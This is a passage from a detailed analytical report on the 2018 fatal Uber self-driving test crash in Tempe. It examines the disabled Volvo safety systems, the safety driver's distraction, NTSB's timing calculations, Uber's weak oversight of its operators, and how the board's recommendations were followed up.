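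The NTSB acknowledged these difficulties but faulted Uber for not replacing what it had removed. Uber's software could brake at no more than 0.71 g, while police tests showed the Volvo could average 0.92 g on that stretch of road. City Safety would also brake to make a crash less severe, which Uber's software would not. In some respects, Uber had replaced a stronger system with a weaker one. This broke no federal standard, since none required such systems.

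Removing one safeguard can be acceptable if the others are strong enough. Uber relied on an operator to compensate simultaneously for the limits on braking, the missing Volvo systems and the software's trouble with pedestrians.

### Would Volvo's systems have prevented the crash?

Volvo ran computer simulations to find out. Its engineers used the vehicle's known position and speed and created 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, with different walking speeds and crossing angles based on video of the crash. They assumed the driver did nothing.

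The simulated system detected that the pedestrian was on a collision course at 50 meters (164 feet). It warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began to brake 1.4 seconds before it. In 17 of the 20 variations, the vehicle slowed enough for her to walk clear of its path. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

The result is encouraging for City Safety, but it depends on favorable assumptions. In every variation, Herzberg walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The simulation also assumed ideal sensors, even though the crash happened at night. At about 45 mph, the Volvo would have reached her from 50 meters away in 2.5 seconds, so the simulated warning must have come almost as soon as the sensors could detect her. Any delay in recognizing a dark figure with a bicycle would have delayed the warning and perhaps the braking. Volvo also had an interest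 in how its own product performed.

City Safety's published limits seem inconsistent with Volvo's simulation results. According to NTSB, the system could avoid or reduce collisions with pedestrians and bicyclists at vehicle speeds of up to 43 mph, and the test vehicle was traveling slightly faster than that when the simulated braking began. NTSB also gives the largest speed reduction as 28 mph for a pedestrian and 30 mph for a bicyclist. From 43 mph, those reductions would leave an impact speed of 13 to 15 mph, higher than in any of Volvo's variations. The slowing for the planned turn may account for part of the difference, but the board does not discuss it.

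Physical tests gave the simulation some support. Thatcham Research, a British research organization for motor insurers, reproduced the crash on a closed course, using a standard XC90 of the same model year at the same speed and a motorized dummy that pushed a bicycle across its path. The Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. Thatcham ran its test in the dark, according to *Fatal Uber self-driving crash would have been avoided had Volvo XC90’s safety* (2018), so it is a useful check on the assumption of ideal sensors. However, NTSB's report does not give the number of runs that ended in a collision or the impact speeds.

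The NTSB also cited tests by Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing program, in which a 2017 Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology avoided a crossing adult at speeds of up to 37 mph. The tests are evidence that the system could recognize and brake for a pedestrian, but not that it would have stopped in time in Tempe, where the Uber vehicle was going faster.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers support, took a firmer view before the investigation ended. IIHS's *Status Report* (2018) considered how automatic braking and better headlights might have helped, and the group criticized Uber for turning Volvo's system off. Its chief research officer, David Zuby, said the system would have prevented or mitigated the crash. In an interview with Claims Journal (2018), he said only that it was "possible" Herzberg would have survived.

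The NTSB said the Volvo systems "might have prevented or at least mitigated" the crash. The evidence supports at least that much. Volvo's simulation and Thatcham's track test both suggest the systems would have made the impact much slower or avoided it, whereas Uber's software did not brake for Herzberg in the second before the alert.

### What Uber changed, and its rerun of the crash

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed on December 20, 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. By then it had changed the vehicle's technology in several ways:

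- Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking now stayed on while Uber's software was driving. Uber had moved its radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which braking command took priority.
- The software kept an object's tracking history when the label changed.
- It could give a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk.
- It no longer suppressed braking in an emergency. Uber had first shortened the one-second period and tested the effect, then removed it.
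- It braked in an emergency even if this would only reduce the severity of the crash.
- The jerk limit rose from 5 to 20 m/s³.

The first of these changes casts doubt on how firm the earlier obstacle was. Uber and Volvo had viewed their systems as incompatible, yet they had them running together within nine months of the crash. NTSB says Uber had planned some of its technical and operational changes before the crash, but does not specify which ones.

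Uber told investigators that false alarms had not increased after it removed action suppression. This suggests that it could have managed without the pause, at least at low speed. But Uber was now testing in Pittsburgh at 25 mph on a single short loop, while its vehicles in Tempe had driven at up to 45 mph on much longer routes. The Pittsburgh tests could not show how often the new software would have braked without cause under the Tempe conditions.

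The new braking rules would have helped in Tempe even if the software had not recognized the danger any sooner. At a jerk limit of 20 m/s³, deceleration reaches 7 m/s² in 0.35 seconds instead of 1.4. If the software had begun to brake 1.2 seconds before the impact, and 7 m/s² was still the most it could apply, the Volvo would have reached Herzberg at 20 to 25 mph instead of 39 mph. It would probably still have hit her. To avoid a collision, the software would also have had to predict her path sooner.

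When the NTSB asked for information on the effect of Uber's software changes, the company ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. Uber reported that the new version detected Herzberg and correctly labeled her as a pedestrian at about 290 feet, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. The software predicted that she would cross into the vehicle's path and began to brake more than four seconds before the impact, which according to Uber would have prevented the crash.

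Uber ran this simulation itself, and NTSB presented the result as the company's own. The software version also contained unlisted changes, so the rerun cannot show how much each change contributed. More importantly, Uber's engineers already knew exactly how the old software had failed on this data, and they could hardly have resumed testing with software that failed on it again. The rerun is reasonable evidence that Uber had fixed the faults that mattered in Tempe, but it provides little evidence of how the new software would handle new encounters with pedestrians.

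## Tempe: where the operator was looking and how much time she had

The operator in Tempe, Rafaela Vasquez, looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up again about 1 second before it. The radar first detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, so Vasquez was looking away for most of the time she had to make up for the software's failure. Video from inside the vehicle shows fairly clearly where she was looking, but what she was looking at is still in dispute.

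### What the camera recorded

A dashboard camera facing into the cabin filmed Vasquez during the trip, and NTSB investigators used the video to time her glances. The Volvo spent almost 39 minutes on public roads before the crash, including 7.5 minutes stopped in traffic. During the other 31.5 minutes, she looked down toward the bottom of the center console for nearly 11 minutes, or 34 percent of the time.

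Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough for a car at the 45 mph speed limit to travel a third of a mile. It came about 23.5 minutes before the crash, on the first lap of the route, on the same section of N. Mill Avenue where the Volvo later hit Herzberg.

In the nearly three minutes before the crash, Vasquez looked down 23 times. Seven of these looks lasted at least 3 seconds, and the longest lasted 6.9. Her final look lasted about 5 seconds, which was longer than most but not exceptional for her.

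Tempe police separately found that the operator looked down 204 times in 11.8 miles and had her eyes off the road for nearly a third of the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber autonomous-SUV driver streamed ‘The Voice’ just before deadly Arizona crash* (2018). Courthouse News reported that police timed her looking away for almost 7 of the nearly 22 minutes the car was in motion. If both figures cover the same driving, she looked down about nine times a minute, for an average of two seconds each time. The NTSB found a similar rate, about eight times a minute, just before the crash.

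The two analyses differ on when she looked up before the impact. Police put it at half a second before and the other analysis at a full second, but neither would have left her time to stop.

### Two phones and a tablet

The camera showed which way she was looking but not the bottom of the console, so investigators used other records to work out what was there.

Tempe police obtained records from the companies whose video apps were on Vasquez's personal phone. According to NTSB, the records showed that her account streamed a television show continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which covers the whole trip. The show was *The Voice*, on Hulu. The cabin video shows Vasquez taking a phone from a backpack about 15 minutes before the drive and putting it in the bottom of the console. Before the Volvo reached a public road, she appeared several times to look at and handle something there. The board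 concluded that her personal phone had distracted her throughout the trip.

Vasquez told the board's investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and her company phone was on the passenger seat. She said that moments before the crash she was using the tablet on which operators recorded unusual events.

The tablet's log contradicts part of her account. She last used the tablet about 19 minutes before the crash, when the system sounded an alert that it was disengaging. She took control three seconds later, recorded the event and switched the automation back on. After that she did not touch the tablet again, and it displayed nothing that required her to. She could still have looked at it, since it always displayed the route and the vehicle's movement, and the log would not show this. The direction of her gaze is better evidence against her account. Investigators judged that she was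 looking below the tablet, although the board gives no margin of error for that judgment.

Her lawyers later gave a third version in *Demand For Dismissal* (Kratter and Morrison, 2022), a letter to the county attorney. They wrote that she was only listening to the show, over the car's Bluetooth, which Uber allowed. They said the phone near her right knee was her company phone, on which Uber required her to follow a constant stream of messages in Slack, a workplace chat app.

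| Account | Personal phone | Company phone | What she was looking at |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB's conclusion | Bottom of the console | Not stated | Her personal phone |
| Vasquez, interviewed by the board | In her purse | Passenger seat | The tablet |
| Kratter and Morrison | Passenger seat | By her right knee | Work messages |

The streaming records establish that the show was playing when the Volvo hit Herzberg, but not that Vasquez was watching it, because listening would produce the same records. The Los Angeles Times reported that police saw her smirk or laugh while looking down. This is consistent with her watching the show, but also with her listening to it while reading something else.

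The defense's strongest evidence is physical. In its letter, the defense says the company phone had a black case and the personal phone a gold one, and that the video shows the difference. According to Phoenix New Times' *Was the Backup Driver in an Uber Autonomous Car Crash Wrongfully Charged?*, the defense also said the company phone's only media app was YouTube and police forensics had traced the Hulu stream to the gold phone. If these claims are right and the phone in the console was the black one, she could not have been watching *The Voice* on it.

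The NTSB report does not settle which phone the video shows. The board mentions only "a cell phone" when describing the video, then calls it "her personal cell phone" in the analysis without explaining how it knew. The defense claimed that mistaken police findings had tainted the report. The board analyzed her glances itself, but it used the streaming records that police had obtained. The NTSB's case page still names her personal phone in the probable cause.

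There are also good reasons to doubt the defense's version. It conflicts with what Vasquez told the board about where both phones were, and with her earlier statement that she was using the tablet, not reading messages. Uber's written rules prohibited operators from using a phone while driving, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to watch Slack, though practice may have differed from the rules. The letter cites no message that she received or read in the minutes before the crash. Records of when messages arrived and when she opened them would test the defense's version much better than her expression on the video.

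No court decided which phone was in the console. Morrison, in *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause*, asked for the case to go back to the grand jury. Prosecutors replied that the operator could present her "alternative account" at trial, as Kratter and Morrison quote them. A judge denied the motion, according to ABC15's *Defense claims woman falsely charged for Uber crash*, but the ruling did not require a finding on the phone. The operator's 2023 plea agreement then ended the prosecution without a trial.

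It is reasonable to infer that she was watching television, but the published evidence does not prove it. It is much better established that she looked away from the road for long periods, and those periods are the same in every account. Which phone she was looking at matters more for responsibility. If she was reading messages that Uber expected her to read, the company had given her, its only human safeguard, a reason to look away.

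### When an attentive operator could have seen Herzberg

NTSB next considered what an attentive person could have done, beginning with whether Herzberg was visible.

Four days after the crash, at the same time of night, police drove the Volvo toward the site at 5 mph. An officer of about Herzberg's height, in similar dark clothing, stood just off the median curb holding a bicycle. The officer driving could see her from 637 feet before the impact point. The test was easier than the real situation because the driver was moving slowly and knew what to look for, but 637 feet is still well beyond the 350 feet at which the radar detected Herzberg. A separate lighting report reviewed by police put the visibility distance at up to 1,700 feet even without headlights, according to Phoenix New Times.

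The Volvo's forward video gives a very different impression, because Herzberg becomes visible only about 2 seconds before the impact, beginning with her shoes. The board warned that the recording was unlikely to match what the operator could have seen, because of the darkness and the camera's quality. Its investigators visited the site at the same hour and found visibility considerably better than in the video.

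They also checked for obstructions, using the recorded positions of the Volvo and Herzberg and the height of the driver's seat. Vasquez had a clear line of sight to Herzberg for the last 5.6 seconds before the impact.

A driver with a clear line of sight to Herzberg would not necessarily have looked at her. At 5.6 seconds before impact, the Volvo was near the end of a long left-hand curve, about to emerge from beneath a highway overpass, and Herzberg was still in the area where the left-turn lanes began. Citing studies of drivers' eye movements, the board reasoned that people on a curve do not usually scan outside their travel lane. It therefore allowed for a later start, at 3.9 seconds, when the Volvo reached the straight section 243 feet from the impact point. Herzberg had just entered the left through lane, which would have put her within the area an attentive driver normally scans.

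The later start may understate how much time the operator had. The curve had a radius of 3,280 feet, and the board noted that its curvature might be hard to perceive over a short stretch. A driver who hardly noticed the curve might well have looked farther ahead.

### How late she could have braked

Police had measured a deceleration of 0.92 g for the Volvo on that road. NTSB calculated that at this rate the car would stop from 44 mph in 2.1 seconds. The board concluded that a driver could have stopped before reaching Herzberg by applying full braking within 3.5 seconds of the radar's first detection, or within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve. It rounded these figures to the "2 to 4 seconds" in its analysis.

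The board evidently subtracted the 2.1-second stopping time from the 5.6 seconds left before impact to get 3.5 seconds. This is too strict, because the Volvo took 5.6 seconds to reach Herzberg while hardly slowing, and a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance. A car that slows steadily to a stop averages half its starting speed, so it covers half the distance it would have covered in the same time without braking.

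It is more accurate to work with distances. A speed of 44 mph is 64.5 feet per second, and 0.92 g is 29.6 feet per second squared:

stopping distance = speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) = 64.5² ÷ (2 × 29.6) ≈ 70 feet

At a steady 44 mph, the Volvo would cover about 135 feet in the board's 2.1 seconds. A driver who started braking at the board's deadline would therefore stop some 65 feet short of Herzberg. The real deadline was about 70 feet from her, which gives these times:

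| Starting point | Distance to impact | Distance left before braking must begin | Time available at 44 mph | NTSB's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar first detects Herzberg | 350 feet | 280 feet | 4.3 seconds | 3.5 seconds |
| Volvo leaves the curve | 243 feet | 173 feet | 2.7 seconds | 1.9 seconds |

In both cases, the operator had about 0.8 seconds more than the board allowed. The available time had to cover noticing Herzberg, deciding to brake and pressing the pedal. Someone who took two seconds to respond after leaving the curve would have stopped about 44 feet short of her. Under the board's figures, the same person would have been slightly too late. According to ABC10, police estimated that an attentive operator could have stopped 42 feet before the point of impact. That is very close to the 44-foot figure, although police may have used different assumptions.

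Slowing the Volvo without stopping it might have been enough to avoid hitting Herzberg, because she was walking out of its path. According to Phoenix New Times' *Self-Driving Uber Crash ‘Avoidable,’ Driver’s Phone Playing Video Before Woman Struck*, police reasoned that braking would have given her another 0.57 seconds, enough to get clear of the car. In most of Volvo's simulations, too, the car avoided her by slowing down and letting her pass.

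These calculations are for an attentive driver. An attentive supervisor might have seen Herzberg just as promptly but waited for the software to slow the car. Uber's software needed about 135 feet to stop from 44 mph within its own braking limits. An operator who waited until the car was that close to Herzberg would have had only 65 feet, or one second, to start full braking. If she had taken 1.5 seconds to react, the Volvo would still have hit Herzberg, at around 30 mph instead of 39.

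Few attentive operators would have waited that long. The software usually changed speed gradually, so someone used to the car would have expected it to start slowing well before 135 feet. With a foot hovering above the brake pedal, as Uber required, the operator could also have responded faster than most drivers. The corrected calculation strengthens the board's finding that an attentive operator would "likely" have had enough time to avoid the crash or reduce the impact. A complete stop is less certain for someone supervising the car than for someone driving it.

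To stop short of Herzberg, Vasquez would have had to start braking fully a little over one second before the impact. She looked up at about that moment, which left her almost no time to react. She could still have reduced the force of the collision. Full braking for the last half second would have slowed the car to about 30 mph, but she steered first and braked only after the impact.

### Was it complacency?

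The NTSB described Vasquez's prolonged distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency", the inadequate monitoring that tends to develop when a system rarely fails. Since her training, she had completed the 11.2-mile route 73 times in autonomous mode, driving more than 800 miles on the same streets. In a separate statement, the board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, cited those 73 successful trips to explain why anyone would look at a phone 23 times in three minutes.

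Even trips with faults could have had this effect. On the night of the crash, the system gave an audible warning that it was disengaging, and Vasquez took over within three seconds. Experiences like that may teach an operator to expect a sound when she needs to take over, but the alert for Herzberg came 0.2 seconds before the impact.

*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced ‘Complacency’* (1993), by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, describes one of the experiments that the board cited. In a simulation, volunteers performed a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored a set of gauges for malfunctions. The volunteers had to catch the malfunctions it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and varied during the session for others.

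After about 20 minutes, volunteers whose routine had constant reliability were much worse at detecting its failures than those whose routine varied in reliability. In a second experiment, the volunteers had only to monitor the routine, and they detected its failures well whether its reliability was constant or variable.

This finding supports the board's general point that people stop checking automation that behaves predictably, at least when they have other things to do. It gives weaker support to the claim that better automation produces more complacency, because the experiment mainly compared steady with changing reliability rather than frequent with rare failures. The board cited other work for that claim. The experimenters also assigned the volunteers' competing tasks, whereas the Tempe operator chose to stream a television show.

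One objection to calling this complacency is that streaming video is a deliberate violation, whereas complacency suggests a gradual loss of vigilance. The timing supports this objection. The show started at 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the Volvo reached a public road, so the operator did not turn to it after a long, dull drive. Uber's rules prohibited phone use, and Arizona law prohibits viewing video while driving. People also look at phones in cars with no automation, so the distraction alone does not prove that automation caused it.

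But a deliberate choice to look away can result from complacency. In an ordinary car, a driver who looks down for 26.5 seconds will probably leave the lane long before looking up. The automation kept the car in its lane, and dozens of uneventful laps could have persuaded Vasquez that looking away was safe. The board described the long glance as both "deliberate engagement in visual distraction" and a failure to monitor the system.

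The board's definition of automation complacency covers inadequate monitoring whatever its cause, so the term mostly describes what Vasquez did. To explain why she did it, the term would also have to mean that the car's reliability made her less watchful. That effect is plausible given the research and her experience on the route, but nobody demonstrated it in her case.

If her lawyers' account is true, the objection is much weaker. Reading messages for her employer would have been part of her job, and her situation would have been closer to that of the volunteers who had other tasks. According to Phoenix New Times, the defense itself blamed complacency, arguing that the work was tedious and that Uber had told operators the Volvo's own automatic braking was always on. An operator who believed that would have thought the Volvo's braking was a backup if both she and Uber's software missed something.

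The NTSB's glance figures cover only the trip that ended in the crash. Video from the operator's earlier shifts could have helped to separate habit from complacency. The case for complacency would be much stronger if she had watched the road closely on her first laps and looked away more after many uneventful ones, and weaker if she had used a phone from the start.

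## Tempe: how Uber staffed and checked its safety drivers

Uber could have reviewed the video of Rafaela Vasquez's earlier shifts, but the NTSB found no evidence that anyone at the company had done so in the nine months before the crash. By the time of the crash, Uber also had her working alone, and its self-driving division had nobody whose only job was to assess the risks of road tests.

### The job on paper

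Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, which was developing the software, had 40 test vehicles, 254 operators and 16 supervisors in Tempe. Applicants had to be at least 21, with one to three years of driving experience, depending on age, and few recent traffic violations, with a limit of three minor ones. Vasquez had two speeding violations in the three years before she joined in June 2017.

Training took at least three weeks. Trainees spent three days in a classroom learning policies and procedures, then two days driving the vehicle manually to get used to it. In the second week they practiced on a closed course and on the road, learned the software's limitations, and took a written test and a driving test. In the third week a mentor rode with them on public roads and decided whether they were ready. The NTSB concluded that neither Vasquez's driving experience nor her knowledge of the system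 was a factor in the crash.

An operator had to supervise the vehicle with hands and foot hovering over the controls, and also "tag" events on the tablet. These events were odd actions by the software, problems with equipment in the vehicle, and things of interest outside, such as a stopped school bus. While the vehicle was moving, the tablet accepted only tags that took one or two touches. If the operator took control, two icons appeared for ten seconds, "Critical" for a potentially hazardous situation and "Autonomy" for a harmless one, and she was to press one if possible. Uber was therefore asking her to look at a tablet within seconds of some of the most demanding moments of the job.

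The instruction to intervene only if a collision was truly imminent was also awkward, because the tablet showed only the route and the vehicle's movement. Operators could not see how the software had classified an object, so they had to judge from the vehicle's behavior, which encourages waiting. The "Autonomy" icon suggests that operators sometimes stepped in earlier, when nothing dangerous was happening, so practice may have been looser than the instruction.

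Uber's disciplinary policy had three classes of infraction, and using a phone while operating a vehicle was in the most serious, punishable by dismissal. Instructors covered the phone rule in the first week of training, and it appeared in a booklet of policies, but operators did not sign it separately. The NTSB faulted Uber for this because separate policies are usual in the industry. A signature would probably have made little difference in Tempe, since, according to the board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, Vasquez knew about the ban.

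### From two operators to one

When Vasquez began training, Uber put two people in each test vehicle. One sat in the driver's seat and watched the road. The other, the "event tagger", sat in the passenger seat with a laptop, followed the vehicle's path and noted anything unusual. In September and October 2017, Uber merged the two jobs. Vasquez had started as an event tagger, and on October 25, less than five months before the crash, Uber switched her training to the single-operator role.

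Uber told investigators that it went from two people per vehicle to one because it wanted to run more test vehicles and because the new tablet had made tagging simple enough for the person driving. The same staff could now crew twice as many vehicles. Other developers put a second person in the vehicle for added safety, according to Claims Journal's *Fatal Self-Driving Uber Crash Prompts Call for Tighter Oversight* (2019).

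The NTSB agreed that the tablet had made the task less complex, but found that the change had removed a safeguard and increased the demands on the remaining operator, who now occasionally had to look away from the road to tag events.

The increase in workload explains little about this crash, because Vasquez had not touched the tablet for about 19 minutes. The empty passenger seat probably mattered more. A second operator doing the tagging on a laptop would not have watched the road constantly, but might have noticed Elaine Herzberg and shouted. The NTSB also described the second operator as a reminder of the driver's responsibilities. Vasquez looked down for a third of the trip, and a colleague in the next seat would very likely have said something.

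This part of the finding relies on reasoning about redundancy, because NTSB did not compare how one-person and two-person crews performed. Two people can also become complacent together. Still, Uber had already limited its own software's braking and disabled Volvo's automatic braking, so it removed the second crew member from a system with few other protections.

In his statement at the end of the report, Landsberg wrote that Uber dropped the observer partly "since everything was going so well", and he called this automation complacency too. Uber did not give that as a reason. But a company whose vehicles complete thousands of uneventful trips can come to undervalue a safeguard, much as an operator does who stops watching the road.

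### Video that supervisors rarely watched

Uber told investigators that managers checked random samples of the video from inside its vehicles. It could not document how often they did this, because it kept records only when a check found an infraction. It also said the checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation. Supervisors told the NTSB they rarely reviewed the video.

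Between April 2017 and February 2018, these reviews identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. Uber dismissed nine of them and gave the other nine remedial training, although the penalty under its policy was dismissal. The figure doesn't show how common phone use was, because most reviews began with a report, and operators whom nobody reported could have used their phones for months without being counted. But Uber knew from these cases, before the crash, that some operators were using phones.

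Uber encouraged operators to report their own violations and those of their peers. After Uber removed the second operator in October 2017, an operator on the road had no peer in the vehicle to see a violation. The change therefore weakened the main trigger for reviewing video as well as the supervision inside the car. NTSB found that the change had made the effects of Uber's poor oversight worse, but it did not describe the link to video review.

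No colleague reported Vasquez, and Uber never disciplined her. Uber gave her a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017, around the time she began working alone. The reward was based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, none of which directly measured whether she watched the road.

It would have been practical to review a ten-minute sample of video from each operator every week. The 16 supervisors in Tempe each oversaw an average of about 16 operators, so this would have taken each of them less than three hours a week. On the night of the crash, Vasquez looked down so often that almost any ten minutes of video would have shown it. NTSB does not say whether her earlier trips were similar, so a review might have caught the problem months before the crash or found nothing.

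Uber also enforced other rules weakly. Its policy was to test operators for drugs before employment, at random and after crashes, but Vasquez never took such a test. Her supervisor came to the scene immediately after the crash but did not ask her to take one. The NTSB ruled out impairment as a factor but used the missing tests as evidence of how Uber treated its own policies. The company's only communication about fatigue was a February 2018 memo reminding supervisors that tired operators could go home without being disciplined.

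The division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department or formal safety plan. Its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also served as safety manager, and so was responsible both for running the tests and for judging whether they were safe. The NTSB concluded that Uber had an inadequate safety culture. The term refers to the shared values, attitudes and skills that determine how an organization deals with safety.

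### The order of the probable cause

NTSB gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system "because she was visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone". It then listed the factors that contributed:

1. Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks.
2. Uber's ineffective oversight of its operators.
3. Uber's lack of adequate measures against automation complacency.
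4. Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired.
5. The Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

The board attributed the three failings at Uber to the company's safety culture.

However, 11 of the report's 19 findings concern Uber's software, staffing or management, and only two concern Vasquez's attention. None of its six recommendations is directed at drivers.

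The number of findings does not establish what caused the crash, and there is a reasonable case for naming the operator first. Her inattention was the failure closest to the impact. If she had been paying attention, she would probably have prevented the crash or reduced its force, even if nothing else had changed. She was trained and knew what the job required.

The case for naming Uber first is that the operator's lapse was predictable. The NTSB wrote that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. A company that relies on one person to do this for hours, and hardly checks on her, should expect her attention to fail at some point. The board also found that Uber's safety culture helped create the conditions for her extended distraction. If that is right, Uber's management partly caused the operator's failure. A list that puts the operator above Uber does not make this clear.

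The probable cause statement also covers the software only indirectly, including the changing labels and the second without braking under Uber's procedures for assessing risk. It does not mention that the vehicle had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before hitting her.

Landsberg voted for the report and did not dispute the order, but he spread the criticism more widely in his statement. He called the crash "predictable and avoidable" and faulted Vasquez for using a phone, Herzberg for where she crossed, and Uber's managers for installing cameras but having nobody monitor them. He also criticized NHTSA for failing to give the states clear leadership on testing. The probable cause names Arizona's transportation department but not NHTSA, although the report faults both.

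The evidence supports including every factor on the list. It supports their order if "probable cause" means the last failure that someone could have prevented. It does not establish that Vasquez's conduct mattered more than Uber's management. To prevent another crash, Uber's management was more important to fix, because replacing Vasquez would have left 253 other operators in Tempe under the same weak supervision. Prosecutors and courts handled legal responsibility separately.

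### What Uber changed for its operators

After the crash, Uber reviewed its own program and commissioned an outside review, which recommended regular unannounced checks on operators. Uber closed its Arizona testing program in May 2018 and laid off almost 300 workers there, as Transport Topics' *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture* reported. When it resumed automated testing in Pittsburgh that December, it had changed most of the arrangements that NTSB later criticized:

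| | At the time of the crash | After testing resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Crew | One operator | Two operators |
| Tagging events | Operator in the driver's seat | Operator in the passenger seat, who also watches the road |
| Check on attention | Occasional video review, usually after a report | Camera that sounds a chime and notifies the supervisor |
| Driving limit | 10 hours | 4 hours per shift, with a break after 2 |
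| Phone rule | Part of a policy booklet | Separate document that each operator signs |
| Drug tests | Sporadic | Regular |
| Responsibility for safety | Head of operations | Separate safety department |

The new camera system reacted when the safety driver had looked away from the road for "several seconds". NTSB does not give the exact threshold, which would have mattered in Tempe because Vasquez's last look down began about 6 seconds before the impact. A chime after 3 seconds would have sounded when the Volvo was about 190 feet from Herzberg. The car needed about 70 feet to stop under full braking, so Vasquez would have had a little under two seconds to look up, recognize the hazard and start braking. A chime after 4 seconds would have left her less than one second.

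The system would have been more useful earlier in the trip. Vasquez had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the first lap, so the system would probably have sent her supervisor a report more than 20 minutes before the crash. An operator who knew that every long look down produced a report might also have put the phone away.

After the crash, Uber also allowed any employee to report a safety concern and request a halt to testing, whereas it had previously encouraged operators to report broken rules. The NTSB does not discuss whether employees had raised concerns about the test program itself.

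The longest project was a safety management system, a formal method of managing risk across an organization that is well established in aviation. Its four parts are setting safety policy, identifying and controlling risks, checking that the controls work, and training staff and communicating with them about safety. Uber hired people with experience of such systems to set one up. In May 2019 it told investigators that full implementation would take four to five years.

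The NTSB wrote that these changes "begin to address" the problems. Its caution was justified because Uber had so far tried them only on its short, low-speed loop in Pittsburgh.

### What became of the six recommendations

NTSB (2019) sent its recommendations to four recipients in December and asked for replies within 90 days. One recipient was the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA), which represents the state and local officials who license drivers and vehicles. The recommendation statuses below are from NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* as it stood in August 2026.

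| Number | Recipient | Request | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-19-47 | NHTSA | Require developers to submit a safety self-assessment before testing on public roads | No closing date |
| H-19-48 | NHTSA | Evaluate the assessments, including how developers monitor operators | No closing date |
| H-19-49 | Arizona | Require a test application with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators | No closing date |
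| H-19-50 | Arizona | Have experts evaluate each application before granting a permit | No closing date |
| H-19-51 | AAMVA | Tell the states about the crash and urge them to adopt the same two measures | Closed December 15, 2020 |
| H-19-52 | Uber | Complete the safety management system | Closed April 26, 2024 |

The 2024 closing date for Uber's recommendation is doubtful. Aurora, a self-driving company that had bought the Uber division, published an interview with the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, in June 2021. In it, Aurora (2021) described the recommendation as recently closed with the rating "Exceeds Recommended Action". Sumwalt confirmed the rating and said only five other highway recommendations had earned it since 2010. The interview is good evidence that the board had closed the recommendation by then, and the 2024 date may be an error or a later administrative entry.

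If the 2021 date is right, the board closed the recommendation well before Uber had expected to finish the system. Sumwalt credited the company with setting up the system, promoting the idea in the industry and working openly with regulators. He was speaking to the division's new owner, which had an interest in the praise, but the board itself decided the rating.

NHTSA turned down both of the board's recommendations. In a March letter, NHTSA (2020) argued that developers had not agreed on how to evaluate the safety information in such reports, and that voluntary disclosure was the "best and quickest way" to make testing more transparent and safer. It promised to reconsider once there was more agreement, and asked the board to classify its response as acceptable.

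The lack of agreement made it hard to judge the software, and NTSB had itself acknowledged that a standard measure of how well a system recognizes objects would be difficult to devise. But a regulator can ask without such a measure how many people are in the vehicle, how often someone reviews the video, and what happens when an operator looks away. Uber's supervision failed on these points, and recommendation H-19-48 specifically mentioned monitoring of operators. NHTSA's guidance at the time only "encouraged" developers to consider whether such monitoring was reasonable.

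Voluntary reporting had also left large gaps. By late 2019, 16 companies had submitted self-assessments to NHTSA, while 62 held permits to test in California alone. Jason Levine of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told Transport Topics that an agency focused on consumers would have required regular reports long before.

In December 2020, NHTSA asked for public comment on a possible safety framework for automated driving systems, and the NTSB responded in its *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021). In August 2026, the NTSB still listed no federal requirement that developers manage safety risks when they test on public roads, though NHTSA's 2021 order makes companies report crashes after they happen.

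The federal government usually regulates vehicles while states regulate drivers, a split that also works poorly for road tests. In *Highly Automated Vehicles*, his testimony to a Senate committee, Sumwalt (2019) warned that it may not be obvious whether the computer or the person is controlling a test vehicle. If each level of government leaves oversight to the other, neither examines how a company staffs its tests.

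Arizona left the staffing and checking of safety drivers almost entirely to developers. A 2015 executive order allowed automated vehicles on the state's roads as long as someone, inside or outside the vehicle, could direct the vehicle's movement if necessary. On March 1, 2018, less than three weeks before the crash, the governor issued a second order requiring companies that tested with nobody inside to declare in writing that their vehicles met certain conditions, such as being able to stop safely after a failure. Companies with a person inside only had to follow existing laws and regulations. Because Uber always had an operator in the vehicle, it submitted nothing, and the state never asked how it trained or checked its operators.

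The governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after Herzberg's death. But Arizona still had not changed its rules when the board finished its report in November 2019, so another developer could have tested there just as Uber had. AAMVA's recommendation did not require any state to act, and in August 2026 NTSB's list described many states as still having no specific risk-management requirements for testing.

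Pennsylvania officials told investigators that the Tempe crash had significantly influenced their July 2018 guidance. To get a permit to test above 25 mph under that guidance, a company needed either a second person in the front seat or enhanced training for a lone operator, and had to explain how it would deal with fatigue and inattention. The permit was voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state had one by late 2019, and all used two operators. California's permit was mandatory and required special training and active monitoring by the operator. The NTSB noted that no comprehensive study had examined whether such state rules make testing safer.

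## The safety board's Autopilot crash reports, 2018 to 2020

No employer trains Tesla owners or reviews video of their driving, so the car has to check that they are paying attention. Between August 2019 and February 2020, the NTSB published reports on three crashes in which that check failed. Autopilot was on in all three, and none of the drivers braked or steered before impact.

| | Culver City, January 2018 | Mountain View, March 2018 | Delray Beach, March 2019 |
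|---|---|---|---|
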